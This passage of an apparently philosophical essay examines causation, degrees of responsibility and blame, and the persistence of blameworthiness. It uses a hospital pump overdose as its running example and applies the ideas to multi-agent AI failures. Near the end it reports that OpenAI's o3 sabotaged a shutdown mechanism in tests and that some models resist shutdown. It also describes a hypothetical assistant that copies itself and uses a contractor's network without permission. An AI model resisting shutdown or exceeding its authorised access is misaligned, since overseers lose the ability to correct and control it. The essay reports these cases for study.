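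Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argued that the equations alone are not enough and added a theory of defaults. In a later version of this proposal, something counts as a cause only if the alternative situation that shows it to be one is at least as normal as what actually happened. In the example with the original drug, suppose the doctor ordered a full-strength bag. A situation in which the nurse keys in the ordered rate is more normal than the actual one, so her keystroke still counts as a cause. A situation in which the pharmacist ignores the order and sends a weak bag is less normal, so his choice no longer does. Most people would probably agree. But if "normal" here means following the ward's rules, then what looked like a purely causal finding depends partly on a judgement about duty. The plain definition avoids this by counting both choices as causes.

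### Degrees of responsibility

The Halpern-Pearl test sorts things into causes, parts of causes and neither. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned its 2001 version into a measure. The degree of responsibility of a choice for an outcome is

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this choice. If the choice is not a cause at all, its degree is 0.

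Suppose eleven people vote and Mr B beats Mr G by 6 to 5. If any one of B's supporters had switched, B would have lost. No other change is necessary, so *k* = 0 and each of the six has degree 1. The five who voted for G have degree 0. If B wins by 11 to 0, five others must switch, bringing the vote to 6 to 5, before a given voter becomes decisive. So *k* = 5, and each of the eleven has degree 1/6. In a vote of 1,001 to 0, each voter has degree 1/501.

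These degrees do not add up to a fixed total. The sum is 6 for the six voters in the close election and 11/6 for the eleven in the unanimous one, so an inquiry could not use the degrees directly to divide the damages between a nurse and a pharmacist. The degrees also do not reflect how much weight each choice carried. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers two voters who control blocks of votes and may split them. The voter with the decisive block has degree 1. The other has degree 1/2, because if the first voter made one change and split his block evenly, the second would be decisive. The second voter would still have degree 1/2 if he had one vote and the first had a thousand.

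Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on the model and on which imaginary situations it allows. With only the two throws and the bottle as variables, her degree is 1/2, because her throw becomes decisive if Billy doesn't throw. In the fuller model her degree is 1, because her throw is already decisive if Billy's rock still misses. But that requires imagining that Billy's perfect shot misses an intact bottle, which is odd. Ruling out that situation returns her degree to 1/2.

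In *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017) adapted the measure to the 2015 definition. They count the variables in the smallest cause that includes the choice, add the number of variables that must stay fixed, and divide 1 by the total. The unanimous voters still get 1/6, since six votes would have to change together. The paper focuses on plans that assign tasks to several agents. If a plan needs two tasks and one agent fails to do its task, that omission has degree 1 for the plan's failure. If both agents fail, each omission has degree 1/2. If a plan needs *n* tasks and nobody does any, each omission has degree 1/*n*.

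This is a sensible way for engineers to measure how critical a choice was. Chockler and Halpern suggest checking that no component of a system has a high degree of responsibility for the system working, since such a component would be a single point of failure. But the measure gives strange results when used to judge what someone deserves. The nurse who sets the pump to 50 has degree 1 if the pharmacist was careful and only 1/2 if he made an equally dangerous mistake with the potent drug, even though she did the same thing and knew nothing about the bag in either case.

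Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame partly separates these matters. It is the agent's expected degree of responsibility across the situations the agent considered possible before acting. They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The man with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as anyone to have the live bullets, all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

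Blame in this sense depends on which beliefs go into the average. A doctor who has no idea that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure has degree of blame 0 for a patient's death, relative to her actual beliefs. A lawyer may argue that she should have read the literature and taken the patient's blood pressure, and her degree of blame is high relative to the beliefs she would then have had. One can also use her beliefs after the patient has died. Chockler and Halpern note that, according to Hart and Honoré, different legal theories have treated each of these three sets of beliefs as relevant.

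"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" acknowledges that its definitions leave out intentions and the other actions the agent could have taken, both of which seem necessary for moral judgement. By these definitions, President Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done and what would have resulted.

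### Degrees of blameworthiness

Alternatives come into a later measure, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) set out in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They compare an act *a* with an alternative *a*′ in two steps. The first is to find how much more likely the act made the harm:

δ = max(0, Pr(harm if *a*) − Pr(harm if *a*′)).

If the alternative was at least as dangerous, δ is 0. The second step discounts δ for what the alternative would have cost the agent:

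degree of blameworthiness relative to *a*′ = δ × [*N* − max(*c*(*a*′) − *c*(*a*), 0)] / *N*.

Here *c* is the expected cost of an act, which may include effort, time, distress or danger. *N* is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and the larger it is, the less these costs excuse the agent.

Suppose the chance of injury is 0.30 if the nurse sets the pump without the second check and 0.05 if she makes the check. (These probabilities are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic easy.) The check has an extra cost of 20 because it takes her away from other patients, and *N* is 100. Then δ is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, the discount is (100 − 20)/100 = 0.80, and her degree of blameworthiness relative to making the check is 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20.

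Her overall degree is her highest degree relative to any alternative. Perhaps she could also have read the rate aloud to a colleague at the next bed. This would have had a cost of 5 and left a 0.08 chance of injury. Relative to that alternative, her degree is 0.22 × 0.95 = 0.209, slightly more than before. Asking the colleague would have been a little less reliable than the full check, but its lower cost gave the nurse less reason not to do it.

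The discount explains why people don't usually blame someone for failing to give up his life to save another. It is also the least settled part of the formula. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction somewhat subjective and expect *N* to vary with the situation. If the inquiry set *N* at 25 instead of 100, the nurse's degree relative to making the check would fall from 0.20 to 0.05. Two people who agree about every probability and cost could therefore still disagree about how blameworthy she was because they chose different values of *N*, and the formula wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

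Someone must also decide which probabilities to use. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor may think a drug safe because she was too lazy to read the warnings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the estimates these people should have had instead of the ones they did have, though the definition allows any probabilities the user considers appropriate. A nurse's training and ward rules help to settle what she should have expected. There is less to go on for an AI agent. One could use the agent's own estimates, if it has any, or what its developers should have known about its errors, and these might give very different results.

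Because the formula uses only probabilities from before the act, the nurse's degree of blameworthiness is 0.20 whether or not the patient is harmed. A colleague who skips the check in the same circumstances, and whose patient is unharmed, is just as blameworthy for the risk. To hold someone responsible for an actual injury, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also need the Halpern-Pearl test and a separate definition of intention. Roughly, a person intends to affect an outcome if she would not have done what she did had it made no difference to that outcome. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the operation caused the death and the surgeon meant to operate, but she did not intend the death.

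Groups are a harder problem for the measure. Suppose that many fishermen overfish and the stock collapses. If each was justifiably confident that the others would overfish, he could expect his own restraint to change nothing, so his degree of blameworthiness is very low. Together they could have saved the stock, so the group's degree is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this "somewhat disconcerting". They suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measure might help divide the group's blame among its members, but leave the details to further research.

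Hiller and Heitzig, who have climate change in mind, avoid the problem by generally not allowing assumptions about how likely other people's actions are. In their version of the firing squad, every soldier has a loaded gun and can be nearly sure that someone else will shoot. Hiller and Heitzig do not think this should excuse any of the soldiers. Like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, they measure responsibility by how far a choice raised the probability of the outcome. They also distinguish known probabilities from cases in which nobody can assign any, as with rival climate models.

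Their rule seems right for the soldiers and the fishermen, but it is less attractive where people have good reason to rely on one another. A nurse who sets a rate relies on the pharmacist to have sent the bag that the label describes, and it would be harsh to judge her as if she should have had no view about that. Measuring causes by probabilities also has a general limit. If Suzy sometimes misses, Billy's throw made the bottle more likely to break, even though Suzy's rock was the one that broke it.

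### Before the act and after it

An agent can reason about responsibility both before and after it acts. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, use the term "anticipated responsibility" for the responsibility an agent could incur by making a choice. Attribution comes later, once everyone has chosen and the result is known. They think an artificial agent should be able to attribute responsibility so that it can repair damage, and to anticipate it so that it can avoid blame and sanctions.

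They combine this with the distinction Ramírez Abarca uses between active responsibility (making something happen) and passive responsibility (letting it happen). In their example, a robot decides in the morning and in the afternoon whether to water a plant, and it may also rain. If the robot never waters the plant and no rain falls, the plant dies. The robot let this happen but did not make it happen, since rain could still have saved the plant.

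Letting something happen in this sense requires very little, so De Giacomo and colleagues add a stricter notion, inexcusable passive responsibility. The agent has no excuse if another strategy would have prevented the outcome and would have done at least as well as its own at preventing it whatever the environment did. If any watering is enough to keep a plant alive, a robot that never waters it has no excuse. But suppose the robot makes only one decision, and too much water also kills the plant. The robot waters it, then it rains, and the plant drowns. The robot let the plant die, because it could have prevented this by doing nothing. But if the day had stayed dry, doing nothing would have killed the plant and watering would have saved it, so the robot has an excuse.

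Attribution would be easy if investigators knew how everything around the agent would have responded to each thing it might have done, but they usually have only a record of what happened. This hardly matters for rain, since the weather does not depend on the robot, but it matters a great deal if the environment includes another AI agent, which might have answered a different message quite differently. De Giacomo and colleagues attribute responsibility if at least one way the environment might have behaved fits the record and would make the agent responsible. This standard is easy to meet, and investigators who meant to punish someone would presumably want a stricter one.

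Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, use anticipated responsibility to choose between plans. In their example, an autonomous car approaches a junction and cannot tell whether a second car nearby has already crossed. Each car can move or wait. If only one moves, it gets across, but if both move at once from opposite sides, they collide. Only a car that moves can be responsible for a collision, so if both choose the plan with the least anticipated responsibility for one, they will not collide, even though they cannot communicate. They might both wait, however, so a car also needs some other goal if it is to cross.

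If the cars do collide, each let it happen but neither made it happen, as with the nurse and the pharmacist. Parker and colleagues also define contributive responsibility, which an agent has if it belongs to a group whose actions brought about the outcome. This covers redundant causes. No single voter in an 11 to 0 election could have prevented the result, so none of them let it happen, but each belongs to a group of six whose votes were enough. All three kinds are causal. For moral responsibility, Parker and colleagues also require that the agent knew its actions would or could lead to the outcome, a condition they treat as necessary but not sufficient.

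### Which AI agent made the task fail

Developers now face this problem in practice when several language-model agents work on one task and the answer is wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the search for the agent and step responsible in systems where agents take turns. They call a mistake in a failed task a decisive error if the task would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step. If there are several decisive errors, they pick the earliest.

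This is a but-for test, so it too can fail when causes are redundant. Suppose one agent misreads a date at step 3, another gets a sum wrong at step 9, and either mistake would spoil the answer. Correcting only one of them does not save the task, so neither counts as decisive. Zhang and colleagues avoid this result by supposing that the later actions also change, "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". The misread date then counts as decisive. But if this means that every agent gets everything right after the corrected step, a harmless early slip would also count as decisive.

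Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. The tasks are real-world questions from two benchmarks, GAIA and AssistantBench. An algorithm built all but one of the systems, each for a particular question. The exception is Magentic-One, a general-purpose system with five agents, including one that browses the web and one that reads files. Three experts went through the logs and recorded which agent was responsible, at which step, and why. This took about 84 hours in all. They were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels, and discussed those until they agreed.

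Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to a language model, mainly GPT-4o, and tried three methods. In one, the model read the whole log and named an agent and a step. In another, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, it repeatedly chose the half of the log that it judged to contain the mistake. The table averages their results over both kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the question.

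| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

No method was best at both tasks. Reading the whole log helped the model compare agents, but the model then located the step less often than random guessing would have. The best result for steps was only slightly better than chance. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and in the longest ones, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. Combining methods raised accuracy for steps to 12.3% on Magentic-One's logs. The model first picked an agent from the whole log and then searched only that agent's steps, which used nearly nine times as much text as reading the log once.

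OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before answering, did not consistently do better than GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures are a baseline but don't show what newer models can do. The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. All three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often, which is probably enough for a developer to know where to start.

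A label that gives only a name and a step number would not be enough to show that the web-browsing agent was at fault. To label some failures, the experts had to visit the same websites and find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. An agent that searched properly for something the site did not contain has something like an excuse. The labels also don't record how likely an action was to fail or how much time or effort the alternative would have taken. One agent's decisive error might be a shortcut that works 99 times in 100 and saves an hour, while another's might be a guess when it could easily have looked the answer up. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula would distinguish between these errors, which the labels do not.

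Often several agents had made mistakes in the same task, but the experts had to choose one. Chockler and Halpern's measure could have given each agent a degree of responsibility instead, though only for agents included in the model. An engineer who gave the web-browsing agent no way to report a missing page never took a turn in the log, so the experts could not have chosen her.

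## From the agent who acted to the person who answers later

The inquiry meets a year after the overdose. Its members may know that the nurse's keystroke caused the injury, but they still have to decide what to do about her. She now works more slowly, checks everything twice, and remembers the shift only in fragments. Her colleagues would say she is obviously the nurse who set the pump, but philosophers disagree about why that should make her answerable. The reason could be that she is the same human being, that she remembers the act, or that she still has the attitudes that led to it. A software agent may meet one of these conditions without the others.

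### Memory and the forensic person

In a chapter added to the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694), John Locke distinguished a man, meaning a living human body, from a person, meaning a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places. He called "person" a forensic, or legal, term because people use it to assign actions and their merit to someone. For Locke, a person extends as far back as her consciousness does. The nurse is the person who made the keystroke if she is conscious of it as her own act. Otherwise she is the same woman but not the same person, and punishing her would be like punishing someone for what his twin did. Most readers take this consciousness to be memory, though Galen Strawson, for one, disputes that reading.

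One difficulty Locke saw is that courts punish a man for what he did when drunk, even if he remembers none of it when sober. He answered that a court can prove the act but cannot tell real from pretended forgetting, so it has to go by what it can know. He thought that on Judgement Day, when everyone's secrets are open, nobody will have to answer for something he knows nothing of. A court may therefore be right to punish a drunkard who, strictly speaking, is not answerable. Tracing the act back to his decision to drink gives a better reason to hold him responsible, since he probably remembers that decision.

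Thomas Reid raised a logical problem in 1785. He imagined a boy who was flogged at school for robbing an orchard, captured an enemy standard as an officer in his first campaign, and became a general late in life. The officer still remembered the flogging when he took the standard, and the general remembered taking the standard but had completely forgotten the flogging. If memory makes the person, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy. This is impossible, because identity is transitive.

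Later philosophers repaired Locke's theory with chains of psychological links. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit called two stages of a life psychologically connected to the extent that there are direct links between them, such as a memory and the experience that caused it, or a desire that persists. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit counted it as strong if the number of direct links over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity requires only an overlapping chain of strong connections. The general is continuous with the boy through the officer, so he can be the same person as the boy without remembering the flogging.

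Khoury and Matheson point out a problem with this repair in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?* (2018). Adults are continuous with their two-year-old selves but have few if any memories, beliefs or desires from that age. The general could likewise be continuous with the boy even if nothing that led the boy to steal remains in the general.

### Becoming and remaining responsible

Khoury had already proposed that responsibility follows connectedness rather than identity. In *Synchronic and diachronic responsibility* (2012), he distinguished an agent's responsibility at the time of an act (synchronic) from the agent's responsibility for it at some later time (diachronic). Both are degrees of moral responsibility, and he explicitly sets causal responsibility aside when he returns to the distinction in *Individual and Collective Responsibility*. His synchronic question about the nurse is therefore how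 blameworthy she was at the keypad, not what her keystroke caused.

He thinks most theorists assume that a person who was blameworthy for an act remains equally blameworthy for as long as she is the same person. In the first of his two cases against this, Bonnie robs a bank and then, to confuse the police, has surgeons divide her brain and put each half into a new body. The two people who wake up, Lonnie and Ronnie, both have her memories and character, and both are delighted that the plan worked. Both seem fully to blame for the robbery, yet they cannot both be Bonnie, since they are two different people. If the surgeons had thrown Ronnie's half away, nobody would hesitate to blame Lonnie, and it is hard to see why Ronnie's existence should change what Lonnie deserves. So someone can be to blame for an act without being the same person as the one who did it.

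The second case is Red, a prisoner in the film *The Shawshank Redemption*, who committed a murder as a teenager and is now a kind, gentle old man. Khoury judges him less blameworthy for the murder than the teenager was, although he is the same person. So identity is not sufficient either. Khoury explains both cases by arguing that responsibility depends on whether the attitudes behind the act persist. An attitude persists if it causes a later attitude with similar content. Lonnie and Ronnie still have the attitudes that led Bonnie to rob the bank, while Red has lost those that led him to kill.

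One could object that these are two questions about one responsibility, not two kinds of responsibility. Matheson (2024) says nearly this in *Blameworthiness Is Terminable*. He holds that a theory of blameworthiness must explain how a person becomes blameworthy and how she remains so, and that both questions concern the same property. He compares blameworthiness to being a good dancer, which someone can be at one time and not at another.

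The objection seems right, and Khoury and Matheson themselves say they use "blameworthiness" in the same sense for both times. But the two questions may still have different answers. The objection also means that Khoury's two questions do not correspond to responsibility as cause and attribution by others, since both concern what the nurse deserves, whatever the inquiry decides.

### Whether blameworthiness can end

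Khoury and Matheson think the idea of permanent blameworthiness is appealing partly because of a confusion. If the nurse was blameworthy on the night of the overdose, it will always be true that she was blameworthy that night. It doesn't follow that she will always be blameworthy, just as someone who swims fast at twenty may no longer do so at eighty.

Khoury and Matheson's main example is Leon, who massacres the inhabitants of an island at thirty. He has drunk from a well that lets him live for centuries. His character changes gradually, as other people's do, but after 500 years nothing of the old one is left. At 530 he is a moral saint who does not remember the massacre and has none of the beliefs or desires that led to it. He is still the same person, whether identity depends on the continuity of his mind or of his body. They hold that he is no longer blameworthy, because to blame someone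 is to represent him as having a flaw, and Leon now has none. They accept that a survivor could reasonably blame him on the evidence available, and that he might owe compensation if he had benefited from the massacre.

Randolph Clarke, who also defended agent causation, takes the opposite side. In *Still Guilty* (2022), he argues that someone who is guilty of a moral offence remains guilty of it forever. Anyone guilty of an offence is culpable for it, and therefore to blame and blameworthy, so the blameworthiness also lasts forever. Clarke claims only that some possible attitude of blame, on somebody's part, would always be fitting, not that offenders deserve punishment forever or that anyone should stay angry with them. In Leon's case, he counts having committed mass murder as itself a flaw, which Leon has had for 500 years.

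Clarke adds two objections. The first is that if death is annihilation, the dead have no attitudes, so on Khoury and Matheson's account Hitler is no longer blameworthy for anything. Matheson replies that people who blame the dead blame them as they were when they were alive. The second objection concerns a serial rapist who takes a pill, knowing that it will turn him into a serial murderer who fully respects other people's wishes about sex. He has lost the attitudes behind the rapes, but it would be incredible if he had thereby escaped responsibility for them. This is a serious problem for any account on which losing a particular motive is enough to end responsibility. To answer it, Khoury and Matheson would need to settle which psychological connections matter, which they leave open.

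Matheson's best case involves a much smaller wrong. A thief apologises, compensates her victim, feels as guilty as she should, and reforms so thoroughly that stealing is no longer an option for her. The victim forgives her. Matheson thinks she is now less blameworthy, and perhaps not blameworthy at all, just as a bear that has lost its claws and teeth no longer merits fear, although it once did. This does not exculpate her, since that would require showing that she was never blameworthy. Matheson asks what attitude of blame could still be fitting towards the thief, given that she has made the amends she owed and it would be a mistake to distrust her.

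Clarke (2025), in *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?*, calls this a forceful challenge. He replies that someone else who knows the thief may still have something to say to her about the theft, and may be unwilling to carry on as normal without first saying it. The victim's forgiveness does not determine how everyone else should feel. Clarke also argues that it is a mistake to forgive someone who is not blameworthy. If the thief's reform had already ended her blameworthiness, the victim would have had nothing to forgive.

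The point about forgiveness is good, but the case of the acquaintance is less convincing. It is easy to imagine holding a theft against a friend for a while, but much harder to see how that could still be fitting after she has lived honestly for decades. Clarke needs some attitude of this sort to remain fitting forever.

The nurse's case is difficult for both sides. She wished the patient no harm, and the attitude behind the skipped check was at most a preference for speed over rules. If the shock of that night removed the preference at once, a theory based on connectedness suggests that most of her blameworthiness was gone by morning, perhaps before anyone had told the family, which seems too quick. On Clarke's view, she is as blameworthy as a nurse who made the same mistake and still skips checks. The inquiry can still treat the two nurses differently, because a decision about a licence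 depends largely on what each would do on her next shift.

### Agents that last a few seconds

Khoury, Matheson and Clarke all discuss people who last for years. Sebo, in *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, considers what would follow if each human being became a new agent every few seconds. The agent that keyed in 50 would no longer exist, and the agent facing the inquiry would not have done it. Sebo accepts that the later agent is not directly responsible. But people are often responsible in some way for what others do, and he argues that the relations that make them responsible also hold between the successive agents in one life.

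Sebo describes four such relations. Someone is complicit if she shares an intention with others and takes part, as each member of a team of assassins does. She is indirectly responsible if she could have foreseen that her act would lead someone else to do wrong, for example by handing him a gun. She is criticisable if she is disposed to do what the wrongdoer did. Sebo imagines identical twins who both drive home drunk on the same night. One kills a child and the other gets home safely, but their relatives can reasonably criticise both. She can also be liable, as when a president has to apologise for a war that a predecessor started.

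He also uses the presidents as a model for a single life. An administration has four to eight years, and it can achieve little unless it continues earlier policies and starts some that its successors will keep. An agent that lasts four to eight seconds depends even more on the agents before and after it. It shares nearly all their intentions and dispositions, and it benefits from what the earlier ones did. So it is usually responsible for the earlier agents' acts in most of these ways at once, which is why ordinary people seem fully responsible for their pasts.

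Sebo tests the theory on three unfaithful husbands. The first is always half looking for an affair, has one, and remembers it fondly. The second is tempted only when he is out at a bar, and lies to his wife afterwards. The third discovers this side of himself on his only trip to Las Vegas, confesses, and makes sure it cannot happen again. Once they are home, the first man is complicit in the affair, the second only in covering it up, and the third in neither. But the third is still open to some criticism and has to answer to his wife. These judgements are plausible, though Khoury could explain many of them by degrees of connectedness, without supposing that agents last only seconds. Sebo's argument does show that someone may have to answer for an act without being the agent that performed it.

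Don Ross, a philosopher and economist, separates agents from longer-lasting selves in a different way. In *Economic Theory and Cognitive Science* (2005), he uses "agent" in the economist's sense, for whatever a consistent set of preferences describes. If the preferences change, there is a new agent. An insect is therefore a better example of an agent than a human being, whose life contains a series of agents. Human selves last longer because other people help shape them. People need to predict one another and work together, so they press each other to keep promises and give consistent accounts of what they have done.

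On this view, the nurse who preferred speed and the nurse who checks everything twice are two agents but one self. This distinction is close to the one between an agent at the moment of choice and a person whom others can identify later. The view also suggests that such persons exist partly because communities need someone to hold to account.

### What persists when the agent is software

Now suppose the hospital's AI agent set the pump to 50. Its weights, which the developers fixed in training, are the numbers that determine how the model responds to a given text. A running instance is one execution of the model on a task. The agent's stored memory consists of notes and records it can read later. Its persona is the name and character its instructions give it, and its account is the set of credentials it uses to send commands to pumps. The hospital is the deploying firm. Before the inquiry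 meets, engineers may have copied the system, given it new weights, or reset it by erasing its memory and restarting it.

| | After copying | After an update | After a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The same in every copy | Different | The same |
| Running instance | Several instead of one | Usually a new one | A new one |
| Stored memory | Shared up to the copying, then separate | Can carry over | Gone |
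| Persona | The same in every copy | The same if the instructions are | The same if the instructions are |
| Account | Copies may share it | Usually the same | Usually the same |
| Deploying firm | The same | The same | The same |

The weights are the closest thing the system has to a character. If the agent tends to misread smudged orders, that tendency is probably in the weights, perhaps together with the instructions, so Khoury's theory seems to favour the weights. But the same weights may be running in a thousand hospitals, and running a model does not ordinarily change its weights, so they cannot distinguish the copy that set this pump from the others. The others are like the twin who drove home drunk and hit nobody. Their tendency to make the same mistake is a good reason to withdraw them all, but their choices did not cause this injury.

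It also matters when the copying happened. If engineers start two instances from the same weights before the order arrives, the instances are like twins, and only one of them sets the pump. If the engineers instead duplicate an instance and its record of the task just after it has sent 50, the duplicates are like Lonnie and Ronnie, and neither has a better claim to be the agent that sent the command.

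The running instance is the best candidate for responsibility as cause, because it had to read this order and set this pump. But like one of Sebo's agents, it may end seconds later, and then the inquiry can't question it.

A follower of Locke would look to stored memory, but records are easy to transfer. If the hospital buys a different vendor's model and gives it the old notes, the new model can describe in the first person how it set the pump, even though it has different weights and may not share the old model's faults. Parfit required an experience to cause a memory of it in the right way, and a file that any system can read probably doesn't meet that requirement. If the hospital erases the notes instead, the agent keeps its faults but loses its record of the act. It is then like Locke's drunkard, except that the engineers can prove it has forgotten. If forgetting were an excuse, the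 hospital could excuse its agent by deleting the notes.

The persona and the account are useful mainly as labels. A vendor can give an old name to a new model, and several instances can act through one account. But an account usually outlasts updates and resets, so investigators can use it to find whoever authorised the system. The deploying firm also lasts, and it can explain itself, pay, and change its procedures. However, it chose to buy the system and let it run unwatched, and did not itself choose the number 50.

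An update may resemble moral reform. If engineers retrain the model until it reads smudged orders correctly, the new version no longer has the fault that led to the overdose. On Khoury's theory, the new version would be less blameworthy than the old one. On Clarke's, it would be just as blameworthy, provided that the old version could be blameworthy at all and that the two versions are the same agent. It is unclear whether either condition holds.

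### How to count AI agents

When many systems work together, it may be unclear how many agents there are. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out small open-source models to examine nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents tell the user that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small models no longer exist. According to the logs, a version of the assistant authorised the routing, but nobody claims that version.

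Arbel and colleagues separate two tasks. Thin identification connects each AI action to a human principal, such as a user or developer. Thick identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can influence the units themselves. They argue that thin identification is not enough because no human fully controls or observes an AI agent's goals. They compare relying on it to a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart when one of its employees went on a murderous rampage. The employee knows his own plans and can prevent the murders more easily than Wal-Mart can.

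They use another pair of twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why the units have to match the goals. Whenever either twin behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did, and the law has to punish both. So the law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. For the same reason, eighteen copies of an assistant might be eighteen agents or one, depending on their goals.

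Arbel and colleagues list six obstacles to finding this out: swarms of copies, cooperation between different companies' models, the gradual replacement of a system's parts, instances that exist only for one task, copies that inherit different amounts of the original's memory, and the difficulty of inferring goals from weights or behaviour. Physical location doesn't help, because one conversation with a language model may run on a changing set of chips in several data centres.

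In 2025, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research tested whether models would resist being shut down, which provides some evidence about how models treat their copies. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when the instructions mentioned shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt described the computer as holding their only copy. Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models extend their self-interest to copies of themselves. The results fit that conclusion, but small changes of wording can affect a model's behaviour for many reasons. An instance giving up its own task to protect another would be better evidence.

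The question already has practical consequences. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models try to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this would remove a model's reason to resist only if the model is trying to preserve its weights. If each conversation is a separate agent with its own goals, storing the weights does not preserve that agent.

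They propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which AI systems would run and publicly identified people would own. This solution does not require anyone to discover the right boundaries in advance. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Each of its official acts would carry a digital certificate that could be traced to the owners, providing thin identification. The owners would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could grant limited permissions to other systems.

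Thick identification is supposed to follow from competition for resources. Whatever an AI agent's goals are, it needs money and computing power to pursue them. A manager would therefore have reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and fail, and those that survived would have coherent goals, even as the models inside them were replaced. They would resemble Ross's selves, in that outside pressure would make them consistent enough for others to deal with.

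This is a prediction about how A-corps would develop in the long run, and many of them could do harm before they failed. Also, an agent that gets into a network with a default password doesn't need to show a certificate. Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and discuss legal mandates. They accept that lower-level systems may not share their managers' goals, but expect those systems to have less power over what the A-corp does. However, the pump agent would need only permission to set a rate, which is the kind of limited permission a manager would give a subordinate.

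## How communities attribute responsibility

The patient's family is angry with the nurse from the first night, without waiting a year for the inquiry. Their anger changes as they learn more about her. They may come to feel sorry for her if she typed an extra zero while hurrying between two emergencies, but for the same injury they will probably resent her for years if she skipped the check because she did not much care what happened to the patient.

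### Reactive attitudes

P. F. Strawson built an account of responsibility on such responses in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). He observed that people care a great deal whether others' actions show them goodwill, indifference or malice. Resentment, gratitude and the other reactive attitudes are responses to this quality of will. They also involve a demand. When the family resent the nurse, they treat her as someone who owed the patient a certain regard and did not show it.

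The demand explains the difference between Watson's excuses and exemptions. An excuse clears the act but leaves the demand on the agent in place, while an exemption removes the demand. Course notes from the Open University describe two groups of exempt people in Strawson's essay. Some are normally responsible but were not when they acted, as would happen if someone drugged the nurse's tea. Others, such as children, are not fully responsible because of who or how they are.

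Strawson thought that people properly take an "objective attitude" towards someone with a lasting exemption, seeing him as someone to manage, treat or train. They may pity or fear him, but they do not resent him and cannot really quarrel with him. Engineers take much the same attitude towards the pump agent when they test it, limit the rates it can send and retrain it.

Philosophers disagree about which thoughts about a person resentment contains, and so about whom it fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares several proposals. For Graham, resentment contains the thought that someone violated a moral requirement of respect. Rosen adds the thought that the person deserves to suffer for it, and Strabbing adds the thought that the person could have acted with a better will. A man might, through no fault of his own, absorb cruel values from his society. Resentment fits him if it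 contains only the thought that he showed ill will, but it may not fit him if Strabbing is right, because perhaps he could not have acted with a better will. The same disagreement would arise over an AI agent that came out of training indifferent to patients, if such a system can have a will at all.

Strawson argued that determinism does not threaten responsibility. We excuse or exempt people because of facts such as their ignorance or lack of a moral sense, and these would not be true of everyone just because earlier events made every act inevitable. He added that abnormality could not be universal. Paul Russell replied that incapacity is what exempts people, and that normal human beings might be incapacitated too. He seems right that being normal is not enough to make someone responsible. If a gas leak confused everyone on a hospital ward, confusion would be normal there, but it would still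 exempt them. Russell's point leaves open whether determinism would incapacitate people in a similar way.

Another worry is that a community may have bad habits of blame. On one reading of Strawson, there are no facts about who is responsible apart from a community's practices, so it is hard to see how those practices could be wrong. R. Jay Wallace accepts that the facts depend in some way on the practices, but argues that fairness is central to the practices. A ward that always blamed its most junior nurse would then be violating a standard its own members are committed to.

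### Blame that looks forward

Blame can also be judged by its effects. The philosopher Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking whom to punish or reward so that people behave better. J. J. C. Smart defended a similar view in 1961. Wallace objects that this leaves out the attitude in blame, which is directed at an individual for a wrong already done. The view also seems to justify punishing a nurse who had done nothing wrong, if that would frighten all the others into making the second check.

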